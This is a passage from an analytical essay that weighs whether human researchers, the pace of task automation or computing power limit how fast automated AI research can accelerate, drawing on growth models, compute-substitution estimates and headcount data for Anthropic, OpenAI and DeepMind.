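Rising share values could account for most of the difference. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) puts Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $350 billion that November, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gives $965 billion for late May 2026. A company normally records a stock award at its value on the grant date. So if Anthropic reduced the number of shares it granted per employee more slowly than the share price rose, its recorded pay went up even if nobody's work became more valuable. The valuation rose almost sixteenfold and stock compensation not quite eightfold, so a Baumol effect isn't needed to explain the increase.

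The two explanations overlap, because investors presumably value Anthropic partly for what they expect its researchers to produce. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes a much larger charge of $72.4 billion. That charge has the same cause, but it records the growing value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, and none of it is pay.

Competition between labs for the same researchers also raises pay, but it can be part of the Baumol explanation rather than an alternative to it. A lab with no rivals could keep most of the gain when its researchers' hours became more valuable, because they would have nowhere better to go. Competing offers raise their pay to reflect that value. But rivals may also bid high simply because investors have given them a lot of money, or because they want to weaken a competitor, and then pay is a poor measure of what an hour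 of research adds.

Comparing pay across roles within a lab would help separate these causes. If judgement has become scarce, pay should have risen fastest for people who choose experiments and assess results, and more slowly for those whose main skill is writing code. A rising share price would have raised pay for everyone with stock, whatever their role. Anthropic's filing gives only company totals here, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. High pay is therefore weak evidence that human hours limit research, although flat pay would have been fairly good evidence against it.

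### Does the cost disease rule out very large gains?

In an essay on houses and code, Coey warns against using the cost disease to predict that AI will change little. An economy's growth rate is an average of the growth in each sector, weighted by how much people spend on it. When code becomes abundant, its price collapses and its share of spending shrinks toward zero, so its growth barely affects the average. Measured growth can then approach zero even in a society that has become enormously richer. Coey compares this with William Nordhaus's work on lighting, where huge improvements in people's lives barely appeared in GDP. Measured growth needn't vanish if statisticians value output at the original prices.

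The statistical part of this objection doesn't apply to research. A lab uses code to produce results, and Coey explicitly leaves such intermediate goods aside. A household can enjoy more light when light gets cheaper, but another million lines of code are useful to a lab only if they help it learn something. Research capacity in Tadepalli's model also isn't weighted by spending, so when it stops rising, research itself has stopped getting faster.

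The difference between slow growth and a low level does carry over. The share of spending that goes to people indicates which input is scarce, but very little about how much research a lab is doing. In the example above, a lab that spends 99% of its research budget on people does nearly six times as much research as it did without AI. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, people's share would be 100% and the lab would do 366 times as much research as it did without AI.

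Coey also argues that the elasticity of substitution can change, because expensive labour gives people a reason to invent substitutes. Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, the standard example of a task that technology couldn't improve. In a lab with a thousand AI workers per researcher, this incentive would be very strong, since saving one hour of a researcher's time would be worth up to 83,000 hours of AI work. The lab could, for example, have many copies of a model check a result before a person looks at it.

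The incentive doesn't guarantee that such substitutes will work, and some demand for people doesn't depend on what machines can do. Coey's example is an audience that wants live musicians. Similarly, if a lab required a person to approve risky training runs, approval would still take a person's time however good the AI became.

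## The case that the limit is real but short

Labs have strong reasons to automate the tasks that still require humans, and each task they automate lets the same number of researchers support more research. People who expect the human limit to be brief can therefore accept nearly all of the case that it exists. They expect automation to continue because the research is largely about teaching AI to do more of what people do.

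A rising ceiling isn't enough by itself, though. It has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### How fast is fast enough?

Tadepalli derives the required speed by adding one assumption to the growth equation, in which AI technology, A, grows at a rate of δR^λ/A^β. The assumption is that better technology shrinks the human-only share:

1 − α = A^(−μ).

Here μ is the capability elasticity. A 1% improvement in A shrinks the human-only share by about μ%, so at μ = 1 a doubling of A halves it. Substituting this into the formula for the human ceiling gives L × A^(μ/(1 − σ)), and a lab working at its ceiling then progresses at

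growth rate = δL^λ × A^(λμ/(1 − σ) − β).

If the exponent on A is positive, progress speeds up as the technology improves, even though L never changes. That happens when

λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1.

This is the capability condition, and Tadepalli calls its left-hand side the capability returns. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The quantity 1 − σ is larger when the tasks depend more strictly on one another.

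Each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far, takes twice as much new work as the one before. For the doublings to get faster, each one must therefore more than double the human ceiling on the pace of research. If the ceiling exactly doubles, each doubling takes as long as the last, and if it rises by less, each takes longer.

In the earlier example with stalled automation, successive doublings of A took 6, 12 and 24 months. With capability returns of 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, they would take 6, 8.5 and 12 months. With returns of 1, each doubling would take 6 months, and with returns of 2, they would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months.

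The required pace of automation is fairly modest if σ is high. At σ = 0.61, a doubling of cumulative research has to cut the share of tasks that only humans can do by about 24%, for example from 20% to 15%. At 0.3 the cut has to be 38%, and near 0 it has to be half.

L doesn't appear in the condition, so hiring makes research at the ceiling faster but doesn't affect whether progress then speeds up or slows down by itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which extra researchers or computing power can speed up AI development without changing whether improvements build on one another.

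### What past progress suggests

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli can't directly observe the share that only humans can do. To infer how fast that share has been shrinking, Tadepalli uses the length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The calibration includes only the part of the improvement that came from better software, and compares it with the growth of frontier-lab staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Staff growth stands in for research growth because people still did most of the research in those years.

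The baseline estimate of the capability returns is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold, though a twofold rise would be enough. Actual research would rise less than the ceiling unless AI labour were also becoming abundant.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The 95% interval for the capability returns is 0.60 to 8.22, and the returns are above one in 85% of draws. In 7% of draws, returns above one are the only condition for self-sustaining acceleration that isn't met. In another 7%, AI labour also fails to grow fast enough. The median return is only 2.01, because the ranges for σ and the pace of automation extend further below their baseline values than above them.

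Tadepalli warns that shares of draws are not probabilities. They depend on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development. So the 85% is a reason to take a short limit seriously, but it is not the probability that the limit is short.

The result is less sensitive to a low σ than one might expect. With Tadepalli's other baseline inputs unchanged, the returns would be about 1.9 at a σ of 0.3 and still about 1.35 at a σ of 0. Uncertainty about σ made the height of the ceiling almost impossible to estimate, but it matters much less for whether the ceiling rises quickly enough.

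The pace of automation matters more. At the slow end of Tadepalli's range, the returns are about 1.4 if σ is 0.61 and below 0.8 if it is 0.3. The slow value is plausible because it comes from the same set of METR tasks as the baseline. Tadepalli fitted the baseline to tasks longer than four hours, and the slow value comes from including all tasks longer than one hour.

Even with returns above one, people can remain the scarcer input for some time. For a lab with 1,000 AI workers per researcher and a σ of 0.61, 10% more AI labour becomes as useful as 10% more staff only when AI can do about 94% of the tasks. At a σ of 0.3, AI must be able to do about 99% of them. In 80% of Tadepalli's draws, the ceiling eventually rises faster than AI labour, so the lab ends up short of AI labour instead of people.

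### Support from models of the wider economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study the same race in an economy with several research sectors. They call growth explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising. Automation can cause this through two feedback loops. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

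Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough, which is more relevant to a partly automated lab.

In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four researchers explain that their more striking threshold, explosive growth once 13% of tasks are automated, assumes a σ of exactly 1, which rules out a human ceiling. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers has less and less effect. They call this "endogenous dampening", consider it an important feature of AI economics, and argue that automating new tasks fast enough can offset it.

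The wider model supports Tadepalli's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about a lab with a fixed staff. In one of its feedback loops, rising output pays for more research, and a lab can't count on that if the extra money can't buy researchers.

Chan and colleagues accept the argument with similar caution. They describe the result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, and note that it depends on automating both software and hardware research. They also say there isn't enough data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how strongly those tasks will hold back progress. Without that data, it is unclear whether the remaining tasks will be automated quickly, even if fast automation would solve the problem.

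### Do the last tasks yield like the first ones?

The weakest step in the argument is treating μ as constant. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of the task length that AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work, whether people still do half of all research or a thousandth of it. The model does not account for the possibility that the last few tasks are unusually difficult.

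There is very little data on this. Tadepalli uses 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times, of which only 15 are longer than four hours and none is longer than 18.5 hours. METR's suite includes harder tasks, but only five of the 31 that METR estimates at eight hours or more have measured lengths.

More measurements of the same kind wouldn't entirely fix this. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context, and METR acknowledges that they differ from real work in these respects. Choosing a research question has none of these features, and neither does judging whether an odd result from a small run would hold in a full-size one. A trend in METR's data is reasonable evidence about how quickly AI takes over well-specified technical work, but it could continue for years while AI made little progress on the judgements that researchers are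 most likely to keep making themselves.

The usual equation for AI improving itself sets the speed of improvement equal to current capability raised to some power. In that equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a slightly different equation also gives faster-than-exponential growth but never reaches infinity. The prediction of infinite capability at a finite date therefore depends largely on the choice of equation. Tadepalli's formula for the human-only share is also a power of A, and measurements from the middle of the range can't show that it holds near the end.

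### If a small core stays human

Suppose AI never learns to do some core of tasks, c, and the rest of the human-only tasks yield at Tadepalli's baseline rate. At first the core hardly matters. But as the other tasks disappear, it makes up more and more of the work that people still do, and only the part outside the core can go on shrinking. If H is the total human-only share, the capability returns become

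3.45 × (1 − c/H).

With a core of 5%, the returns are 3.1 when people do half the tasks and 1.7 when they do 10%. They fall to 1 when people do about 7%, and below that progress slows down, even though AI is still taking over new tasks. With the median returns of 2.01, progress starts to slow when people do about 10% of the tasks, at which point half of the remaining human work belongs to the core.

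Strictly speaking, any core at all rules out self-sustaining acceleration, because the human ceiling then has a maximum that it can never pass. But this could be a technicality. If σ is 0.61 and the core is one task in a million, the maximum is about two quadrillion times the output of the same staff without AI. Larger cores give more meaningful limits:

| Core that stays human | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
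|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

The speed of the approach matters as well as the final height. The next table follows a lab that begins with half its tasks automated and has unlimited AI labour. It sets σ to 0.61 and both λ and β to 1, and fixes the time scale so that the first doubling of A takes six months if there is no core. The number of days is only illustrative.

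| Doubling of A | Days with no core | Days with a 5% core | Human-only share afterwards, with the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 183 | 206 | 23% |
| 2nd | 33 | 62 | 12% |
| 3rd | 6 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 4th | 1 | 25 | 6.1% |
| 5th | 0.2 | 33 | 5.4% |
| 6th | under 0.1 | 55 | 5.2% |
| 7th | under 0.1 | 101 | 5.1% |

With the core, the human limit weakens for a while and then returns. The lab speeds up until the fourth doubling and then slows down, with each doubling eventually taking about twice as long as the one before. It still completes seven doublings, a 128-fold improvement, in about 17 months. The same improvement would have taken about 190 years if automation had stopped at 50%. A persistent core can therefore prevent the formal condition from being met and still allow a period of very large, rapid progress.

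According to Epoch AI's review *Explosive Growth from AI*, the whole economy could go through a similar short burst of explosive growth if automation happens quickly, perhaps in less than ten years, even though some work would still need people. The review adds that the strength of this argument is unclear because nobody knows how much more productive AI would be at the tasks it takes over.

Burtsev also finds that a self-amplifying phase can be temporary. In that model, the phase usually ends because good ideas within one approach to AI run short, and a major scientific advance could extend it.

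The column without a core errs in the other direction, by making progress too fast. A lab can't double its technology in five hours if the improvement depends on a training run that takes several months. Ord argues that growth can head towards infinity only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop approaches zero, and that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once labs could no longer shorten the loop. The model without a core may still describe the first few doublings well, but the later ones aren't credible.

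### How large could the core be?

Some of the core may exist by choice, such as human approval of risky experiments. Better AI can speed up approval by preparing clearer evidence, but more code or more experiments can't substitute for it. For such a task, σ is probably close to 0, even if it averages 0.61 across research. Tadepalli's model uses one σ for every pair of tasks, so it can't represent a lab whose last human tasks are also the hardest to work around. If σ were 0, a core of 5% would limit research to 20 times the old output.

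Burtsev notes that human review can become a bottleneck as the volume of research rises. A review step that takes almost no staff time at today's pace could therefore matter a lot in a lab that produces a hundred times as many results. But involving people doesn't by itself slow the loop. Burtsev allows that a lab could keep many people involved and still pass most of AI's contributions on to the next system if it evaluates and integrates them efficiently.

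There are also reasons to expect the core of human-only tasks to shrink. As human hours become more valuable, a lab can direct its research at automating the tasks that still need them. Tadepalli's formula leaves this out because its human-only share depends only on the general level of technology. A broadly capable AI model might also learn several of the last tasks at once. Full automation would end the human limit, but the formula never allows the human-only share to reach zero, and Tadepalli says a different theoretical model would be needed to study that case.

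Anthropic probably has some of the data needed to estimate the core. Tadepalli reports that the company has divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals. Ratings of the same categories over several model generations would show whether the slowest ones are becoming more automated or whether the total is rising only because AI is improving on the rest.

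## The case that computing power limits research before people do

The third position expects computing power to run short before people do, because AI workers run on chips, and so do the experiments that test their ideas. If AI took over all 378 task categories that Anthropic tracks, human hours would no longer limit the company's research, but the supply of chips still would. A lab can start using a better model almost immediately, but better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out.

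Cunningham and colleagues treat chips for training, for experiments and for running AI workers as separate possible bottlenecks. The evidence on the last two comes from different work and has different weaknesses.

### Spreading the same chips over more tasks

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, enough chips for 10,000 AI workers, and 100 research tasks of equal size. When AI can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets 200 AI workers, and each of the rest gets 20 people. Automating more tasks helps a lot at this stage.

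When AI can do 90 of the lab's 100 tasks, each of those tasks gets about 111 AI workers, and each human-only task gets 100 people. When AI can do 95, each of those gets only about 105 AI workers, while the other five would get 200 people each. The lab then does better by moving some people back to tasks AI can do, until every task has 110 workers, human or AI. In this example, automating more than about 91 tasks adds nothing, because the lab's research capacity can't exceed that of its 11,000 workers.

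To do more research with the same chips, the lab then needs AI that gets more done per chip. Tadepalli calls this efficiency and compares its growth to population growth among AI researchers. If a 1% improvement in AI technology, A, raises efficiency by η%, a lab whose AI workers far outnumber its people eventually progresses at a rate proportional to A^(λη − β). Progress speeds up by itself only if

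λη/β > 1.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires both this efficiency condition and the capability condition, and the lower of the two returns determines the long-run pace.

Tadepalli estimates the left-hand side from two growth rates. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and frontier-lab staff, which again stands in for research effort, has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these rates (0.92 by 0.86) gives returns of 1.07, which means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If that figure were below 2, progress could slow down. The 95% interval for the returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. They are above one in 56% of draws and lower than the capability returns in 80%. The efficiency condition alone fails in 37% of draws, and the capability condition alone fails in 7%.

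The baseline estimate of returns is so close to one that the choice of data decides the result. Tadepalli's main source measures how fast the computing needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, inferred from the prices of models that anyone can download. Used alone, that source gives a 3.2-fold fall each year and returns of about 1.36. Because it covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which the model doesn't strictly call for. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

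The condition also describes the long run, and human hours can be the scarcer input for much of the time before then. Even past the crossover, a new researcher adds as much as a new AI worker, but neither adds much. The lab in the example would have to double its staff to gain 9%.

### Experiments need chips too

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI workers. When an AI worker tests an idea about training data, the model doesn't count the chips needed for the test, but in a real lab the small training runs would compete with that worker for the same hardware. Tadepalli says the model can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would prevent acceleration.

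Leaving out computing could matter a great deal. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers research in which computing has a weight of about two thirds and labour one third. Doubling the labour then raises research effort by only 26% if the chips stay the same. Counting computing this way divides the returns to software research by about three, which puts them below one. The calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at 1, so the result doesn't depend on the two being complements. A baseline of 1.07 would fall below one after a much smaller reduction.

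If computing and researchers are complements, the limit is stricter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, chip rental prices and computing. They estimated how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. In their first specification, the source of the 2.58 mentioned earlier, a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing is associated with about six times as much computing per employee, which suggests that labs substitute one for the other very readily.

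The second specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models. It produces the estimate of −0.10, which is effectively zero.

The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose a lab's wages stay flat while computing gets ten times cheaper and the largest training runs get 100 times bigger. The lab keeps its staff and buys 100 times as much research computing. If we measure raw computing, the price fell tenfold and the quantity rose 100-fold, so σ is 2. If we measure full-size experiments, the lab runs as many as before even though each now costs ten times as much. It didn't replace any of them with people, so σ is 0.

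The choice therefore depends on whether a useful experiment has to grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw computing were the right measure, adding training computing as a control shouldn't have changed the first estimate. It changed the estimate completely, which supports the second specification. But the second has worse data. They had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every lab, a ratio that comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of full-size experiments constant by construction. The first estimate isn't solid either, because it drops to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated another way. A value below 1 would make the inputs complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell.

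If σ is near zero, a lab with a fixed supply of chips would struggle to accelerate its research. Whitfill and Wu assume in their model that AI can already replace researchers completely. Even then, progress can't explode with σ near zero unless ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. But a σ near zero would not show that chips are the scarce input today. When chips and researchers are strict complements, a shortage of either limits research, so a lab with idle chips and too few people would have the same σ.

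Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that the bottleneck is weaker than this. If labour and computing had equal weight and σ were 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only sixfold on today's chips. If σ were 0.83, the limit would be 32-fold. The note argues that a limit below tenfold is implausible, based on AI researchers' answers about what they could do with abundant labour. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, options with no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

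The note also has a historical argument. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is some evidence against the view that such experiments were the limit throughout. If they used to be plentiful and people were scarce, though, the limit could have shifted to experiments since. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but other results may be a poor guide to the largest models.

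### Wouldn't rich labs have hired the people already?

Some sceptics of a fast acceleration argue that labs' spending shows computing power limits research more than engineering time does. Frontier labs have enormous budgets, and the world has plenty of competent software engineers. If a shortage of engineering hours were holding research back, the labs would already have hired enough people to fix it. Their chips already run experiments around the clock, so another thousand engineers would only lengthen the queue. AI engineers might be even worse, because running them would take chips away from the experiments.

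The argument gives some reason to doubt that labs are short of people in general, but it doesn't show that they have enough of the people they can't hire in bulk. A lab can find a thousand engineers by advertising, but probably not a thousand people who can tell which promising ideas will still work in a full-size training run. It also can't pay somebody to think ten times faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would go if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but people who believed that chips were the only limit would have predicted almost no speedup.

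The labs also don't appear to have all the researchers they can use. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in under two years, though many of the new employees aren't researchers. A lab that keeps hiring presumably thinks the next person is worth the money. Sceptics who say that both chips and senior researchers' judgement limit research accept that people are a limit, though a much smaller group of them.

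### Three companies with the same amount of computing

The 2025 forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers the effect of having less labour instead of more. It compares three companies with the same total computing power, counted in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
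| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a frontier lab | a frontier lab after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one. The post's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much labour slows progress tenfold, gaining even more should speed it up at least tenfold, and the author's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects little from AutomatedCorp has to either explain why SlowCorp would do so much worse than NormalCorp or accept that it would do nearly as well.

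The author cuts staff only fivefold in the downward case but raises it 50-fold in the upward case, to account for the difficulty of using many workers at once. Each change has about a threefold effect under the penalties assumed in the post.

The post concedes that the two steps may not be symmetrical. A wheat farm with a hundred times less water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times more water hardly helps. A lab that has balanced its spending on people and chips might be in the same position. The author doubts this because research computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Today's ratio of people to chips is therefore unlikely to be special.

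A commenter answered that the number of near-frontier experiments hadn't grown over that time. If labs had been limited to experiments the size of AlexNet, they might have run out of people to plan them, and more computing power would have stopped helping. The author suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, a loss equal to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought this plausible but doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could have produced today's reasoning models. Models that small may be too weak to show whether the methods behind reasoning models work.

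Another commenter objected that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody today knows how to use that many. A SlowCorp that had always worked this way would have automated far more of its experiments and would do better, though it's hard to say by how much. By the same reasoning, AutomatedCorp would do worse at first, since it has one chip per researcher and would also need new methods. Forethought answers that fast-thinking AI might reorganise research within days or weeks.

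The post's numbers are less extreme than they seem. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much researcher time as NormalCorp, so a 20-fold speed-up means that each doubling of labour makes research about 30% faster. Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third gives 26% per doubling and a total speed-up of about 14-fold. One side emphasises the size of the initial jump and the other whether progress would then keep accelerating, so both could be right.

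### One more researcher, or the same money in chips

The positions differ on how a lab should spend its next million dollars. Anthropic spends more than $1.2 million per employee a year on personnel. If human hours on the remaining tasks are the limit, a researcher who can do those tasks adds more to research than $1.2 million of chips would, because the lab already has plenty of computing power. If computing power is the limit, the chips add more, and the researcher has to wait for computing time. If the human limit is real but short-lived, the researcher adds more today, but that advantage shrinks with each generation of models.

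Present estimates are too close to settle it. Suppose that 1% more people and 1% more chips together would raise research output by 1%. People are then the better purchase if 1% more of them raises output by a larger percentage than their share of the budget. That share was about 0.35 at Anthropic, counting stock. The post's guesses imply that 1% more labour adds about 0.4%, which slightly favours people, and Ho and Whitfill's weight gives 0.33%, which slightly favours chips. (The post's figure also includes gains in quality and speed that a lab can't buy with one ordinary hire.)

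A well-run lab would also show a near-tie under any of the three positions, because it would move money towards the better purchase until the two were equally valuable. A gap can last only where money can't close it, because the lab can't hire the right people or its next data centre isn't finished. To find such a gap, a lab could extend the experiments with randomised computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose. It could randomly assign some teams another researcher and others chips of the same cost, then compare their results after several months. The lab would have to record whether teams used the chips for experiments or for AI workers. If chips improve results more than an extra researcher does when used for experiments, but not when used for AI workers, then computing power for experiments is the limit, and neither hiring nor automation will do much to raise it.

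## How fast labs can add researchers

Most of the calculations so far hold a lab's staff fixed. Tadepalli does so because acceleration that depends on hiring isn't self-sustaining. But labs hire quickly. Anthropic's workforce has doubled almost six times since the start of 2023. The human ceiling is proportional to the number of researchers, so if all the new employees did research, each doubling of staff would double the ceiling.

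### Staff counts since 2023

The earliest counts below come from The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* and are apparently for 2023. Anthropic's figures for the end of 2024 and for September 2026 come from its listing documents, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The June 2026 figure is an estimate from Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*. The later OpenAI figures are the ones The Straits Times relayed.

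| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | |
| March 2026 | | about 4,500 |
| June 2026 | about 4,750 | |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 | |
| End of 2026 | | about 8,000 (plan) |

Anthropic's headcount grew about 3.3-fold a year through 2024 and about 2.7-fold a year after that. OpenAI's grew about 2.2-fold a year between February 2023 and March 2026, and its plan requires roughly the same pace for the rest of 2026.

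Published estimates are similar. Tadepalli cites two, Ho and Whitfill's 2.3-fold a year for OpenAI and Davidson and colleagues' roughly 2.4-fold a year across AI labs since late 2022. The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and only 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. DeepMind started from a larger base and was still much larger than the other two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. That comparison doesn't include Meta, whose AI researchers also work inside a much larger company.

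Estimated growth rates depend on whose headcounts are used. Using only Epoch AI's data, which rely on press reports, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gets 1.7-fold growth for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. Market-research firms often report higher headcounts, and the post's author doesn't know why. Revelio Labs, for example, puts Anthropic at 617 employees in 2023, about twice The Information's number. According to Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026), Revelio counted 1,314 at the end of 2024, 40% more than Anthropic's own count.

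Anthropic kept growing in 2026, with Revelio's headcount estimates rising from 3,013 at the end of 2025 to 4,747 in June, a pace of about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's progress toward doubling its workforce is harder to judge without a headcount later than March. The plan meant about a dozen hires a day, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI*, and the company was still advertising 749 roles in August, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026).

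### What hiring does to the ceiling

In Tadepalli's baseline, staff grows by 0.86 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.4. At that rate, staff doubles in just under ten months and grows by a factor of about 1.5 in six months. If researchers are a constant fraction of staff, the human ceiling rises by the same factor.

A fairly small increase in automation can raise the ceiling as much as six months of hiring. At a σ of 0.61, the same effect takes a cut of about 15% in the share of tasks that only humans can do, for example from 50% to 42%. At a σ of 0.3, it takes a cut of 26%, from 50% to 37%.

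Sustained hiring does reduce the slowdown that a fixed ceiling causes. In the earlier example with stalled automation, successive doublings of AI technology took 6, 12 and 24 months. If the lab's research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, the same doublings take about 5, 7 and 8 months, and later ones settle at just under ten. The lab's progress then stays roughly steady without further automation for as long as it can keep hiring at that rate.

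Anthropic can't keep growing its staff 2.4-fold a year for very long, since at that rate it would have a million employees by late 2032. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* forecasts no hard limits on staff growth before 2033, which seems optimistic, at least for people who can do frontier research.

Even with hiring at this pace, people are becoming scarcer relative to AI. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, faster than staff at either company. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. At its recent growth rate, Anthropic's staff would have roughly doubled over those months. The 250-fold figure covers sales and operations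 as well as research, and a dollar of usage isn't a fixed amount of work, but AI labour per researcher very likely still rose a great deal.

### How many of the new employees do research

In early March 2026, research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026). Sales and related roles were the largest category at both companies, and their share had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, with especially fast growth in technical jobs that help customers use AI.

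Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees, 300 of them researchers, grows to 2,400 employees in a year. If 12% of the 1,400 new employees are researchers, the research staff grows by 56%, from 300 to 468, while the whole company grows by 140%. The ceiling then rises by about 25% in six months, instead of the about 50% it would rise if the research staff grew as fast as the company.

The 12% probably understates the growth in people who contribute to research. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one posting might produce ten hires or none, and their research category presumably leaves out many engineers who keep training runs working. Sci-Tech Today, a weaker source, counts 1,948 people who joined Anthropic between January and July 2026, of whom 623 (about a third) took technical roles and 414 went into sales. That technical share is well above 12%, but most new employees still took other roles.

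DeepMind's total headcount is growing much more slowly than OpenAI's, but its research staff could be growing about as fast. Denain and Hutcheson point out that Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind doesn't need to hire many salespeople of its own.

The distinction also affects Tadepalli's estimates of whether progress can accelerate by itself, because they divide past AI progress by staff growth. If research labour grew by 0.64 log points a year, the low end of Tadepalli's range, the efficiency returns would be 1.44 instead of 1.07. Slow research hiring would therefore mean that the number of human researchers limits progress more today, but also that labs got more progress from each addition to their research staff than the baseline assumes.

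### Why new researchers take time to help

Experience with frontier models is scarce partly because few people worked on them until recently. In early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 460 employees between them, including those who weren't researchers. Other labs and former employees add to the pool, but few candidates have five years of experience because hardly anyone was doing this work five years ago. FirstIn lists some OpenAI research roles that had been open for two or three years by August 2026. That could be a sign of scarcity, or OpenAI may leave general advertisements up.

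Visas and security checks add delays that a lab can't always pay to shorten, and the main labs' processing times aren't public. Opening offices abroad avoids some visa problems but is expensive. OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025 and spent about £2.3 million on each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Most of that was salaries and share awards, so a rising share price may have inflated the figure, as at Anthropic.

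New hires also take time to become productive. Suppose a new researcher contributes nothing for the first six months. In a lab that grows 2.4-fold a year and loses nobody, about 35% of the staff have been there for less than six months, so the effective workforce is only about 65% of the headcount. This workforce equals the headcount of six months earlier, so it also grows 2.4-fold a year. Slow onboarding therefore lowers the limit that staffing puts on research, but the limit rises just as fast.

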